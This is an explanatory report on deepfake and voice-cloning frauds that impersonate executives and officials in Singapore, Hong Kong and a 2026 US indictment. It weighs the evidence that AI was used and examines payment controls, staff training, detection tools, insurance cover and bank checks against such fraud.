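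Police arrested two Singaporeans who had helped open a corporate bank account for the money. Like the 71 people arrested in Hong Kong, they had helped receive the funds. The person who impersonated the chairman has not been publicly identified.

Singapore's police announced a second business case alongside this one. In late April 2026, staff at a Singapore commodity trading firm paid US$6.6 million to a fake supplier's account in Oman, and police recovered all of it. The criminals used email rather than a real or synthetic voice. They registered a domain that differed from the supplier's only in the order of two letters, and the staff paid the full amount the next day.

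### What one case does to the statistics

Singapore's police recorded S$57.3 million in losses to business email compromise in the first half of 2026, up 193% from S$19.5 million a year earlier. Reports rose more slowly, from 156 to 262. Some might cite these figures as evidence that AI has made executive impersonation more profitable, particularly since police now list "digital manipulation" among the methods behind this type of scam.

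The chairman case alone could account for the increase. Police classified it as business email compromise, although it began with a WhatsApp call. It involved US$36.3 million, or roughly S$46 million, and without it losses would have fallen to about S$11 million.

That may overstate its effect, because police may not have counted the whole sum. If they counted all of it, plus the US$6.6 million sent to Oman, the other 260 cases would total less than S$3 million, or around S$10,000 each, compared with an average of S$125,000 a year earlier. If they counted only the US$9.7 million that left the Singapore company, the other cases would average about S$140,000, much closer to the earlier figure. In that case, losses rose considerably even without the two big cases, though mostly because there were more reports.

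Either way, the increase did not continue. AsiaOne's *Business email scam loss surges to over $63m* (2026) reports that police had received at least 414 reports by 2 December, with losses of at least S$63.9 million. The five months after June thus added 152 reports but only S$6.6 million in losses. Losses in this category depend so heavily on a few very large frauds that half a year's total is weak evidence of how common the fraud is, and no evidence of how often criminals clone a voice.

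The two police forces also classified the chairman case differently, Singapore as business email compromise and Hong Kong as an account takeover. A regional count of such frauds that added up national categories would include this case under two headings, or under one if it excluded Hong Kong's category.

### A fake meeting with the prime minister

In the third case, the criminals posed as officials instead of executives, but used much the same script as in the finance director's case. The Singapore Police Force described the case on 14 May in its *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).

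The victim, whom police do not name, received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet. It told him to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email in the Secretary's name asked for urgent funding assistance over the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom meeting with what appeared to be the prime minister and other officials. He then followed instructions on WhatsApp to send at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million) in several payments to a company's bank account.

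A foreign crisis was a good pretext because it explained why the government was in a hurry and why officials from other countries were in the meeting. Police believe the criminals picked business professionals who had dealt with government officials before, and who would therefore be less surprised to hear from the Secretary to the Cabinet. Such people were also riskier targets, because they could contact the real official. The victim eventually felt that something was wrong, contacted the Secretary on 14 May, and learned of the fraud.

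The non-disclosure agreement probably seemed more natural here than in the company frauds, since a government might well want to keep a briefing on a foreign crisis private. The criminals also asked for a copy of the victim's identity card, as a real office might before a sensitive meeting. Police do not say what happened to the copy.

The email included a letter of guarantee, with what looked like the prime minister's signature, stating that the Singapore government would reimburse the money within 15 business days. This made the payment look like a three-week loan to a reliable borrower, so the victim could feel that he was helping his country at little risk. It also gave him no reason to worry about the money after a week, and by then the criminals could have moved it almost anywhere. The company frauds didn't require such a promise, because an employee who pays for an acquisition doesn't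 expect the money back.

Besides the audio and video, there were two warning signs: the email in the Secretary's name came from Proton Mail, where anyone can open an account, and the money supposedly meant for the government went to a company. But by the time the victim saw the account details, he had already heard from someone who appeared to be the prime minister.

The Singapore Police Force (2026) had warned of such meetings in an advisory on 6 May, which described invitations to meet the president and ministers online, non-disclosure agreements and requests for identity cards. Some earlier victims, like the finance director in 2025, realised they had been deceived only when the criminals asked for more money. Police have not said whether the man who lost S$4.9 million paid before or after the warning.

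### What the footage shows

On 16 May, police said they had obtained footage of the meeting, and Mothership (2026) published a video credited to the police. This is much better evidence than the public has from the Arup case.

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the call appeared to include Singapore's president, prime minister and another minister, representatives of its central bank, Canada's foreign minister, a senior adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and participants from the investment company BlackRock and Dubai's financial centre. The victim was introduced as one of several private-sector guests who were supposedly being asked for help. The fake officials took turns describing the situation in the strait, and the fake prime minister closed the meeting by acknowledging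 the victim's attendance.

An acknowledgement like that can be recorded in advance for a particular viewer, who will probably take it as proof that the speaker is there. The criminals could have reused the rest of the meeting for other victims and replaced only that clip.

Police list three signs of manipulation:

- The speech did not match the speakers' lips, which suggests that someone had laid new audio over existing video.
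- All the speech came through one account, whereas in a real meeting each speaker's voice comes through their own.
- The background was distorted, and a partly hidden Zoom logo did not line up with the foreground.

The second sign is the most telling because a bad connection cannot explain why the prime minister of Singapore and the foreign minister of Canada spoke through the same account. The other signs can have ordinary causes, since a bad connection can put speech out of step with the lips and a virtual background can look distorted around a person's head. Most likely, one person played a prerecorded soundtrack to the whole meeting, in which case none of the officials could have answered a question.

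Even this footage does not quite prove that the voices were AI-generated. The first two signs show that someone dubbed the video, which a human mimic could also do, and the third concerns only the picture. Police call the speech "inauthentic" but have not published an analysis of the audio. Voice cloning is still by far the most plausible explanation. The criminals needed convincing voices for several well-known people from different countries, all of whom have given long public speeches, and software could imitate them all more easily than a group of mimics could.

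The police also narrowed their claim about the video. On 14 May they wrote that the criminals had fabricated the participants with deepfake technology. Two days later, when they had the footage, they wrote that the criminals had used the technology to edit "some portions". The South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*, a report by the broadcaster CNA, calls the whole conference AI-generated, which goes further than the later police statement. Much of the video may have been real footage of officials speaking about something else, which is what Hong Kong police suspect happened in the Arup meeting.

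The victim paid despite visible flaws in the fake meeting. He had less chance of noticing them than investigators, who already knew the meeting was fake and could replay it. According to police, a scammer posing as a lawyer also contacted victims separately after the meeting and persuaded them to transfer the money. As in the finance director's case, the criminals used a character whose voice the victim had never heard for the live conversation.

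Neither police statement mentions any recovered money or any arrest over the S$4.9 million. On 9 May, police charged three people with suspected SIM card offences in earlier cases that followed the same method. The charges do not concern the fake video. To impersonate the Secretary to the Cabinet on WhatsApp, criminals have to get a phone number from someone to open an account.

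## The US indictment over $129 million taken with fake executives and lawyers

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Prosecutors accuse the three men of belonging to a group that used AI to pose as chief executives and lawyers and took about $129 million from companies around the world between 2024 and 2026. No court has tested these allegations, and all three men are presumed innocent.

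The case is relevant to Asia-Pacific partly because some of the money allegedly passed through bank accounts in Singapore and China. Police in Hong Kong and Singapore have mostly arrested people who held or opened the receiving accounts, so the public knows the Asian frauds mainly from the victims' side. The US prosecutors, however, have charged men they accuse of posing as lawyers on the phone and laundering the proceeds, and they describe how the group divided the work.

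### From the first message to the transfer

Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars, describes how the fraud allegedly worked. Someone posing as the chief executive contacted an employee with deepfake audio or video and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The impostor then referred the employee to others posing as lawyers at a major international firm. The employee wired the money to an account the group controlled. The group converted it into cryptocurrency to hide its origin before sharing it out.

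*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the group picked employees authorized to transfer large sums. It sometimes sent the employee a message through an electronic signature platform before a phone or video call. Prosecutors have not publicly explained why they think this helped, but a message from a well-known signing service looks like ordinary business, and an email filter is unlikely to block it.

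Edelson describes one attempt in October 2024, when an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message that appeared to come from the chief executive. It said that the companies involved in a deal required a non-disclosure agreement, and told the employee to contact a lawyer. The employee then authorised a payment of $2.85 million, which the firm's operations department stopped at the last moment.

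Edelson doesn't say what the operations department noticed. Its staff had presumably not heard from the supposed chief executive or lawyer, so they saw only an odd payment. The impostors had fully persuaded the employee but no one else, so the firm kept its money.

This group did not invent the use of fake lawyers, who had already appeared in the frauds of 2019 and 2020 and in the Singapore case of March 2025. As in the Singapore case, using a fake lawyer means that criminals don't have to imitate the chief executive for long. They can also reuse much the same lawyer character and the same script at every company, whereas imitating each chief executive requires new recordings and a new manner of speaking. A small group could attack many companies this way, because it would have to tailor only the short imitation of the chief executive to each one.

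### Who allegedly did what

Prosecutors say Soall usually played the lawyers. He allegedly kept a script titled "lawyer call", with language meant to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues. If so, persuading victims to keep quiet was a planned part of the fake lawyer's role. That choice makes sense, since employees expect lawyers to insist on confidentiality and may be reluctant to argue with them about it.

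Hazan allegedly laundered the money. Prosecutors say he boasted that he had laundered money since 1994, had handled more than $400 million in the previous three years, and was "number one all over the world". The journalist Jonathan Greig (2026) combines two of these claims in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI to help steal more than $100 million*, giving the total as $400 million since 1994. Edelson and Information Age both give the period as three years.

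The $400 million Hazan said he moved in three years is about three times what the whole group is accused of taking, so either he also worked for other criminals or he was exaggerating. A money launderer who wants customers has a reason to exaggerate, which makes the figure poor evidence of how much he moved. His criminal record is better established. Edelson reports that a federal court in New York convicted him of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008.

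Neither Greig nor Information Age gives Sheetrit a specific role. Edelson reports that he founded a digital marketing company, which in March 2026 announced a division to help businesses appear more often in chatbots' answers. That service doesn't involve cloning voices, so it isn't evidence that he was the group's AI expert.

The two reports also don't identify who played the chief executives, the role in which a convincing clone mattered most. It could have been one of the three men or one of the other co-conspirators prosecutors say were involved. The $129 million is the total taken by the whole alleged conspiracy, and prosecutors have not said how much went to each defendant.

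### The reported losses

Press reports give the business and location of six victims but not their names. Information Age gives losses for three of them, citing the indictment, and Greig gives losses for all six.

| Victim | Alleged loss, US$ million | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech company, United Kingdom | 11.6 | Information Age |
| Pet food company, Florida | 5.2 | Greig |
| Hospital system, Missouri | 4.8 | Information Age |
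| Finance company, Massachusetts | 4.6 | Greig |
| Hospital, California | 2.9 | Greig |
| Bank, Rhode Island | 2.7 | Information Age |
| Total | 31.8 | |

For the losses both reporters cover, Greig gives "nearly $5 million" for the Missouri hospital system, $2.6 million for the bank and $11.5 million for the British company. The $0.1 million differences between their figures look like rounding, with one reporter rounding up and the other dropping the last digits.

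The victims include a bank and two other financial companies, whose staff presumably know more about payment fraud than most people. Their losses suggest that awareness alone may not protect a company. Hospitals are less obvious targets, but they also make large payments, and their senior managers often speak in public.

The six losses average $5.3 million, and the largest is less than half of what Arup lost. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the group would have defrauded about 24 companies to reach $129 million. This estimate is rough because reporters may have picked out the larger losses, in which case there were more victims. Either way, the alleged fraud depended on many payments of a few million dollars each. A company that watches for transfers as large as the US$36.3 million taken in Singapore may miss these smaller ones.

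The six losses also account for only a quarter of the alleged total. Neither report says who lost the remaining $97 million or how much has been recovered. The FBI has asked other companies that may be victims to come forward, so investigators apparently doubt they have identified every victim.

### Was any victim in Asia-Pacific?

None of the six victims described is from Asia-Pacific. Five are American and one is British. But the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) refers to victims "all over the world", and some of the other $97 million could have come from companies in Asia. There is slight evidence against an Australian victim, because the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, used other cases when it wanted local examples.

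The known connection with the region is that some of the money passed through accounts there. Information Age lists accounts in the United States, Spain, Portugal, Greece, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China, "among others". Greig's shorter list includes China but not Singapore. Neither gives an amount for any country, so the share that passed through Asia could have been large or trivial. They also don't specify whether "China" includes Hong Kong, which matters because much of the money in the Singapore cases went there.

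If an American hospital's money passed through Singapore, that would reverse the usual picture of the region as the place where the victims are. It would not be surprising, though, since the used-car company's €15 million went from Spain to Hong Kong. Large international transfers are normal in a financial centre, so criminals who move millions through one are less likely to attract attention.

Neither Greig nor Information Age reports any link between the defendants and the Asian cases, and Information Age mentions what is evidently the Arup fraud only as a similar con. The dates don't rule out a link, because the Arup fraud, the attempt on the finance director in Singapore and the call from the fake chairman all happened between 2024 and 2026, before the first arrest. The March 2025 case also involved a non-disclosure agreement and a fake lawyer, but criminals were using much the same story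 in 2019, so the similarity is weak evidence that the same group was behind it.

### "Super intelligence" means ordinary AI

The Justice Department says the men used "super intelligence", or "SI", by which it means ordinary AI. The term suggests a technology far more advanced than voice cloning because it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

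According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The prosecutors followed the order's wording when they announced their charges five weeks later. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order changed the vocabulary of federal agencies but left existing legal definitions of AI alone for now. News organisations mostly changed the phrase back to "artificial intelligence", as in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

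The new term makes AI fraud cases harder to count. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a blog post about the charges, notes that the department's release does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Anyone who searches federal press releases for that phrase will miss one of the largest AI fraud cases.

Jamie McDonald, the US Attorney whose office brought the charges, also called the technology "groundbreaking". Nothing described in the published allegations would require more than ordinary commercial voice-cloning software.

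### What is the evidence that they used AI?

Prosecutors say more firmly that AI was used here than police have in most of the Asian cases. They allege that the group used AI to imitate both executives and lawyers, and they mention the technology in the title of their press release. Edelson writes that the group used AI-generated voices and, in some cases, faces, which suggests that voices were more common.

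There is little published evidence for the claim. Greig and Information Age describe the indictment without mentioning a recording of a call, analysis of the audio or cloning software on a defendant's computer. According to Bot Mutiny, the department's release does not name the tools. Greig reports that the impostors mimicked the chief executive's voice or image "on the call", but not whether they answered questions, so these could have been live conversations or prepared recordings. In the attempt described in most detail, on the New York investment firm, Edelson mentions a message from the fake chief executive but no voice.

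The evidence may still be strong, because an indictment sets out accusations and prosecutors usually keep most of their proof for trial. The details about the script and Hazan's boasts suggest that investigators have obtained some of the group's documents and messages. If they also have its computers, they may have found samples of executives' speech, finished clones or receipts from a voice-cloning service. Police have published no such evidence in the Hong Kong and Singapore cases.

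The allegation that the group used AI to imitate lawyers is harder to explain, because the employees probably didn't know the lawyers' voices. But the group allegedly impersonated attorneys at real firms, so a matching face might have helped on a video call if a careful employee had looked up the lawyer's photograph. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* describes the lawyers as British, and software could have given the caller a suitable accent or disguised his own voice. These are guesses, and the group may have used AI for the lawyers only occasionally.

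A conviction would not necessarily establish whether the voices were made with AI. Bot Mutiny lists seven counts against each of the three men: conspiracy to commit wire fraud, wire fraud, two counts of aggravated identity theft, conspiracy to launder money and two counts of money laundering. None of them requires proof of AI. For identity theft, prosecutors have to show that a defendant used a real person's identity, and a human mimic who gives a real chief executive's name does that too. If the men plead guilty, much of the evidence may never become public.

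### Arrests and extradition

Police arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June 2026, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment only after the third arrest, probably to avoid warning the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* describes Hazan as Israeli, Sheetrit as Israeli-Emirati and Soall as Spanish-British.

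The United States has requested the extradition of all three. The requests were pending when the US Department of Justice announced the charges, and Information Age still described them as pending on 17 November. Extradition courts do not decide guilt, so they may hear little of the evidence about AI.

Neither Greig nor Information Age reports a response to the charges from any of the men. Defence lawyers often advise clients to say nothing while they contest extradition, so this is not a sign of guilt.

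Greig reports that each man faces up to 104 years in prison. The figure is the sum of the maximum sentences of 20 years for each of five counts and two years for each count of identity theft. American judges rarely impose maximum sentences one after another, so a convicted defendant would probably receive far less.

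## How companies have changed the way payments are approved

The operations staff who stopped the US$2.85 million payment in New York apparently never heard a fake voice. In other known attempts, the person who took the call refused to pay, usually for reasons that had little to do with the caller's voice. Payment controls are meant to stop fraud even when nobody becomes suspicious.

### Attempts that failed

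In October 2024 Sunil Bharti Mittal, chair of the Indian conglomerate Bharti Enterprises, told a conference that a caller imitating his voice had ordered one of the group's senior finance executives in Dubai to make a large transfer. According to NDTV's *When Sunil Bharti Mittal's Voice Was Faked By AI* (2024), the executive realised at once that Mittal would not order a payment that way. ThePrint's *When scammers cloned billionaire Sunil Mittal's voice to con his executive* reports that Mittal later heard a recording and was "stunned" by how closely it matched his way of speaking.

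The call imitating Mittal is one of the closest known matches to Interpol's description, and investigators would have had a recording to examine, but the only published evidence that AI made the voice is Mittal's opinion. The executive avoided the fraud by knowing Mittal's habits, and the same call might have worked if Mittal had regularly phoned to order payments.

In July 2024, an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a big acquisition. Bloomberg's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* (2024) reports that the number and profile picture were unfamiliar. In the phone call that followed, the executive noticed slightly mechanical intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, according to Bloomberg. The question ended the attempt,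 but the executive asked it only after becoming suspicious.

In August 2024, Sam Mitrovic, an IT consultant in Melbourne, received a call in which a synthetic voice claimed to be Google support and said someone was trying to get into his account. The voice did not imitate anyone he knew or ask for a payment. Information Age reports that he asked for the details by email and saw that the sender's domain did not belong to Google. The phone number was a less useful check because it appeared both in online reports of similar scams and on a genuine Google support page.

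In a more recent example from Asia-Pacific, the Singapore finance director refused to make a second payment in March 2025. These cases show what can stop a fraud, but not how often that happens, because they are attempts that someone noticed and chose to discuss.

### The main controls and their weak points

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate treasury staff, asks its members every year which controls they use. The 2026 survey, sponsored by the bank Truist, received 465 responses in January 2026 and asked about business email compromise (BEC) in general (AFP, 2026).

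| Control | Companies that use it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Phoning the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Verifying changes to invoices and bank details | 96% | 58% |
| Banning payments based on emails or other insecure messages | 91% | 53% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

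The ratings are opinions, not measured results. Most of these controls are also so common that the survey could hardly compare losses at companies with and without them.

Phoning the payee, the highest-rated control, would do little against a fake chief executive. It works when a criminal poses as an existing supplier, because the real supplier can deny having changed its bank account. In executive impersonation, the payee is often the criminals' own shell company, and whoever answers its phone will confirm the payment. The employee needs to call the executive who supposedly gave the order instead.

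A call-back check also fails if the number comes from the criminal. One company told AFP that its staff had phoned the number in a fraudulent email to confirm new bank details. It kept its money only because its system failed to save the new details and a later wire bounced.

Asia Insurance Review's *The assumptions cyber cover was built on are breaking* (2026) argues that voice clones can now defeat call-back checks. That claim is too broad, because a clone helps only if the criminals answer the call. Calling a number already on file usually prevents that, and calling the executive's office or assistant may help if the criminals control the executive's own number.

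Requiring two approvers helps only if they judge the payment separately. Suppose each would approve a fraudulent payment one time in five. Both will approve it one time in 25 if their judgements are independent, but close to one time in five if the second trusts the first. Another company in the AFP survey paid bogus invoices from a hacked supplier mailbox after the invoices had passed "all approval steps".

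Payment limits and delays restrict what a deceived employee can do. Criminals can get around a limit on each payment by asking for several smaller ones, as they may have done at Nikkei America. A limit on the total that a new payee can receive in its first month is harder to avoid. A delay helps only if staff use the time to check for fraud.

A fixed rule that no executive can waive also makes it easier for junior staff to refuse a payment request. An accounts manager can tell the supposed chief executive that the system won't allow the payment, which is less awkward than accusing the boss of being an impostor. The rule fails if the company makes exceptions for urgent or secret deals, because criminals will claim that their request involves one. AFP recommends setting standard payment times and scrutinizing emergency payments.

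An agreed code word makes the kind of check the Ferrari executive improvised with his question routine. People may forget the word, send it in a message that criminals can read, or feel too embarrassed to ask the chairman for it. A caller may also claim to have forgotten it, so the company needs a rule against approving payments without it.

Some companies have added video checks. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) describes a company that overhauled its procedures after someone faked a wire request on Slack, a workplace messaging service. New suppliers had to confirm their bank details in a recorded video call. The recording would help investigators. But a criminal posing as a supplier could appear on camera, with or without a deepfake, so the check is useful only if the company arranges the call through a contact it already trusts.

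### When the chief executive is the person deceived

Suppose someone posing as a group's chairman phones the chief executive of its Singapore subsidiary. The caller describes a secret acquisition and asks the subsidiary to send US$5 million to a company it has never paid. The chief executive believes the story and tells the finance chief to send the money, much as happened in Singapore in April 2026.

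| Control | What happens | Does it stop the fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| The finance chief calls the chief executive back | The chief executive honestly confirms the order | No |
| The finance chief phones the payee | The criminals' company confirms the payment | No |
| A second approver reports to the chief executive | The approver probably relies on the chief executive's word | Probably not |
| The chief executive asks for an agreed code word | The caller cannot give it | Yes, if the chief executive asks |
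| Someone calls the real chairman on a number on file | The chairman knows nothing about the deal | Yes |
| Head office must approve and check its own records | Head office finds no acquisition | Yes |
| A new payee can receive only US$1 million in its first month | The other US$4 million stays in the account | No, but it limits the loss |
| The bank holds payments to new payees for five days | The money stays in place for five days | Only if someone checks in time |

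The code word could still work, but it requires the chief executive to challenge the chairman. Approval by head office is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone at the subsidiary suspecting fraud. The approver should get proof of the deal directly from head office, since criminals can forge a letter or a contract.

The chief executive must not be able to remove these controls alone. They offer little protection if one call from the chief executive can persuade the bank to raise the limit or skip the delay. The finance chief also needs to know in advance that asking head office about a payment never breaches confidentiality, even if the deal is secret.

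In the April 2026 case, the first payment left four days before the chief executive checked with the real chairman. A five-day hold would have stopped all the money from leaving if the check had still happened on the same day. Genuine acquisitions usually take weeks or months to arrange, so a company could normally allow for such a delay.

In 2019, the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to Hungary after a call imitating the voice of his German parent company's boss, according to ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025). The callers then asked for more, claiming they had already reimbursed the first payment. Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company* reports that he refused because the reimbursement had not arrived. A third call came from an Austrian number, which made him more suspicious. Approval by the parent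 company could have stopped the first payment.

### Does staff training work?

The best evidence on training concerns phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. The researchers sent ten kinds of simulated phishing email and tested whether training reduced the number of people who clicked the links.

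According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than others at avoiding phishing scams. Training that appeared immediately after someone clicked reduced later clicks by only 2%, and 75% of people spent a minute or less on it. The choice of email made far more difference. 1.82% of recipients clicked on a link to update a password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy.

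Training may even backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated campaigns. People who clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap arose because some people are more likely to click in general. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

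One possible explanation is that employees learned that a mistake had no consequences. Pages that explained how scammers exploit emotions and mental shortcuts, or that clearly urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect. The study was not a randomised trial, so the estimates depend on how well the statistical adjustments worked.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) found a much better result than the healthcare trial. Employees received a simulated phishing email about once a month, with training, and their susceptibility fell by about half within six to eight months. Frequent practice might explain the difference. But the study measured progress against a January baseline, and employees never received the same email twice, so differences between the emails could account for some of the improvement.

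There is less evidence on phone calls. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), voice phishing succeeded 6.6% of the time and email phishing 48.3%. Participants who rejected the calls most often cited distrust. These results depend on the scenarios and on who is supposedly calling, so the rate for calls from a familiar executive could be different. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system made real phone calls to volunteers playing a company secretary who could reveal passwords but not send money.

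It is also unclear how many companies train staff for deepfakes. Information Age cites a 2024 survey by GetApp, a software-comparison site, in which 71% of 241 Australian IT professionals said their companies ran deepfake awareness sessions and 47% said they simulated attacks. In *How deepfakes are reshaping cyber insurance, and exposing policy blind spots* (Garlick, 2026), Ethan Godlieb, a British insurance broker, says he has yet to see any training on how to spot a fake video. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different countries and probably different kinds of company.

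Since people are poor at recognising cloned voices, training is probably more useful if staff practise the approval procedure. Robinson and Cheang (2026), in *The increasing threat of deepfakes to perpetuate frauds in Asia*, recommend simulation exercises and several steps of authorisation for payments. In a useful exercise, someone posing as the chairman would press the finance team to skip a check. None of the studies above tested this kind of training.

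### Detection software

Few companies seem to rely on AI to detect payment fraud. In the AFP (2026) survey, 17% used it for any purpose, and the others mostly cited immature technology, cost, or satisfaction with their existing controls and banks. Of those using AI, 45% said it had improved their detection of deepfakes, which is about 36 companies if all 465 answered. These were self-reports, not test results, and 40% of respondents did not know whether they had experienced a deepfake incident.

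Adoption was higher in a survey of 713 anti-fraud professionals by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and SAS, which sells fraud-detection software. SAS's *Deepfake fraud surges* reports that 25% of respondents' organisations used AI or machine learning against fraud, up from 18% in 2024. Many respondents worked for governments or banks, so the figure is a poor guide to adoption in an ordinary company's finance department. Both surveys also count tools that detect unusual transactions, which are quite different from software that analyses the audio of a call.

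Deepfake detectors are becoming easier to buy. Zoom launched one for live meetings on 10 March 2026, according to Thiel's *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water*. Thiel gives no accuracy figures, and in independent tests of other detectors, error rates rose considerably after audio passed through a meeting or messaging service. Zoom's detector also cannot check calls on WhatsApp, the channel used in the April 2026 case.

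### What insurance pays for

A company might expect its crime insurance to cover money stolen by an impostor. National Law Review's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* (2026) explains why standard American policies often don't:

- Employee theft cover does not apply because the employee was deceived and stole nothing.
- Computer fraud cover may not apply because a person, not a computer, made the transfer.
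- Funds transfer fraud cover may not apply because the bank received a genuine instruction from an authorised employee.

Cyber insurance often excludes these losses too, because cyber insurers expect crime insurers to pay. Companies can buy an add-on, usually called a social engineering endorsement, that covers payments an employee was tricked into making. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the insurer Chubb had introduced one that covered fraud by phone as well as email, up to US$250,000 per loss.

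The usual limit on insurance cover has hardly changed since. DeField, Weeks and Moore (2026) write in *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* that cover is often US$250,000 or less, about 1% of what Arup lost. The company may also have to bear a large initial share of the loss, known as the retention. In their example, a policy pays up to US$100,000 for a fraudulent transfer, but only after US$1 million in covered losses, so a company that lost US$499,000 would receive nothing. Companies can buy extra crime cover worth millions of dollars.

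Insurers may also refuse to pay if staff skipped a required call-back or second approval. An employee who skips the check is the most likely to fall for a fake executive, so the condition can remove cover when the company needs it. The insurance broker Keilty considers such checks sensible but advises clients to avoid policies that make them a condition of cover. From the insurer's side, the condition gives companies a strong reason to follow their own rules.

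How an insurance policy defines fraud can matter as much as its coverage limit. An insurance specialist interviewed by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said many older crime policies cover only instructions sent by email or in writing, which could exclude a phone call or a Zoom meeting. Carlton Fields summarised a US appeals court case about a policy that instead excluded fraud carried out through emails to employees. A fraud that combines an email with a call could therefore lead to a dispute under either type of policy.

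In two other American rulings from 2026, courts read these policies narrowly. Simpson Thacher's *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter* (2026) reports that in March a federal court in Mississippi rejected a claim by a law firm that had bought a social engineering endorsement. The impostor had posed as a new client. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), the insurer argued that the policy covered only impostors posing as someone who already did business with the firm, and the court found the wording unambiguous. Under similar wording, a company might struggle to claim for a payment ordered by someone posing as a lawyer it had never hired.

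In April, a South Carolina court considered a US$250,000 loss at another law firm, where a bookkeeper had wired money to a hacker posing as the boss. American Legal Blogger's *South Carolina Court Of Appeals Rules Endorsement Covering Theft Did Not Cover* reports that the firm's theft cover did not apply. Courts in Hong Kong or Singapore could rule differently, particularly if the policy wording differs.

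Some insurers now mention deepfakes explicitly in their policies, but the clauses cover different things. Coalition (2025) announced a clause for Australia and several Western countries. It pays for forensic analysis, legal work to remove a deepfake from the internet, and public relations. It is mainly for fake videos that damage a company's reputation, and the announcement does not list stolen money among the new benefits. A clause from BOXX Insurance (2026), a Canadian company in the Zurich group, is more relevant because it expressly covers social engineering with deepfakes. BOXX's announcement does not state a limit for such losses.

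The insurance broker Aon reports that social-engineering fraud claims in Asia-Pacific rose by 233%, but does not give the number of claims. Aon's *A Resilient Response to Social Engineering Risks in Asia Pacific* also estimates that only about 6% of the potential market in the region has cyber insurance. Aon earns money by arranging this cover, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. But if the estimate is roughly right, most companies in the region could not claim on a cyber policy after a fraudulent transfer, and would need crime cover with the right endorsement.

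## How banks, police and regulators have responded

A bank's ordinary security checks don't flag a wire transfer ordered by a deceived finance director, because the instruction is valid. If the bank phones to check, the director will confirm the transfer.

Victims moved the money themselves in more than 80% of scams in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* (Chris Banks, 2026). To stop such a payment, a bank has to find something suspicious about the payment or the receiving account.

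### What a bank can still check

| Warning sign | Bank best placed to see it | Against a fake supplier | Against a fake executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payee's name does not match the account | Receiving bank | Often useful | Little use |
| The receiving account is new | Receiving bank | Useful | Useful, but real deals also use new companies |
| The payment is unusual in size or timing | Sending bank | Little use if an invoice was due | Useful, but a real acquisition is also unusual |
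| The money leaves again at once | Receiving bank | Useful | Useful |

A payee-name check compares the name the payer types with the name on the receiving account. It works against a fake supplier because the invoice carries the real supplier's name but the account belongs to someone else. In a fake acquisition, the criminals can give the true name of their shell company, and the names will match.

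An account's age is a better clue, though criminals can get around it by using an old account. The account in Dubai's Operation Monopoly had been open since 2018.

The clearest sign of fraud is often how quickly the money leaves the receiving account. In Singapore in March 2025, about 99% of the finance director's payment went on to Hong Kong. Only the bank that held the receiving account could have seen this transfer, and it had no reason to know the victim or the pretext for the payment. The sending bank knows its customer's habits but can see little of the receiving account.

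All of this is harder across borders, where the sending bank may have only an account number and the name its customer typed. Interpol reports that fraudsters in Europe increasingly use accounts opened in the victim's own country to avoid the extra attention that foreign payments attract.

### Singapore's payment holds leave companies out

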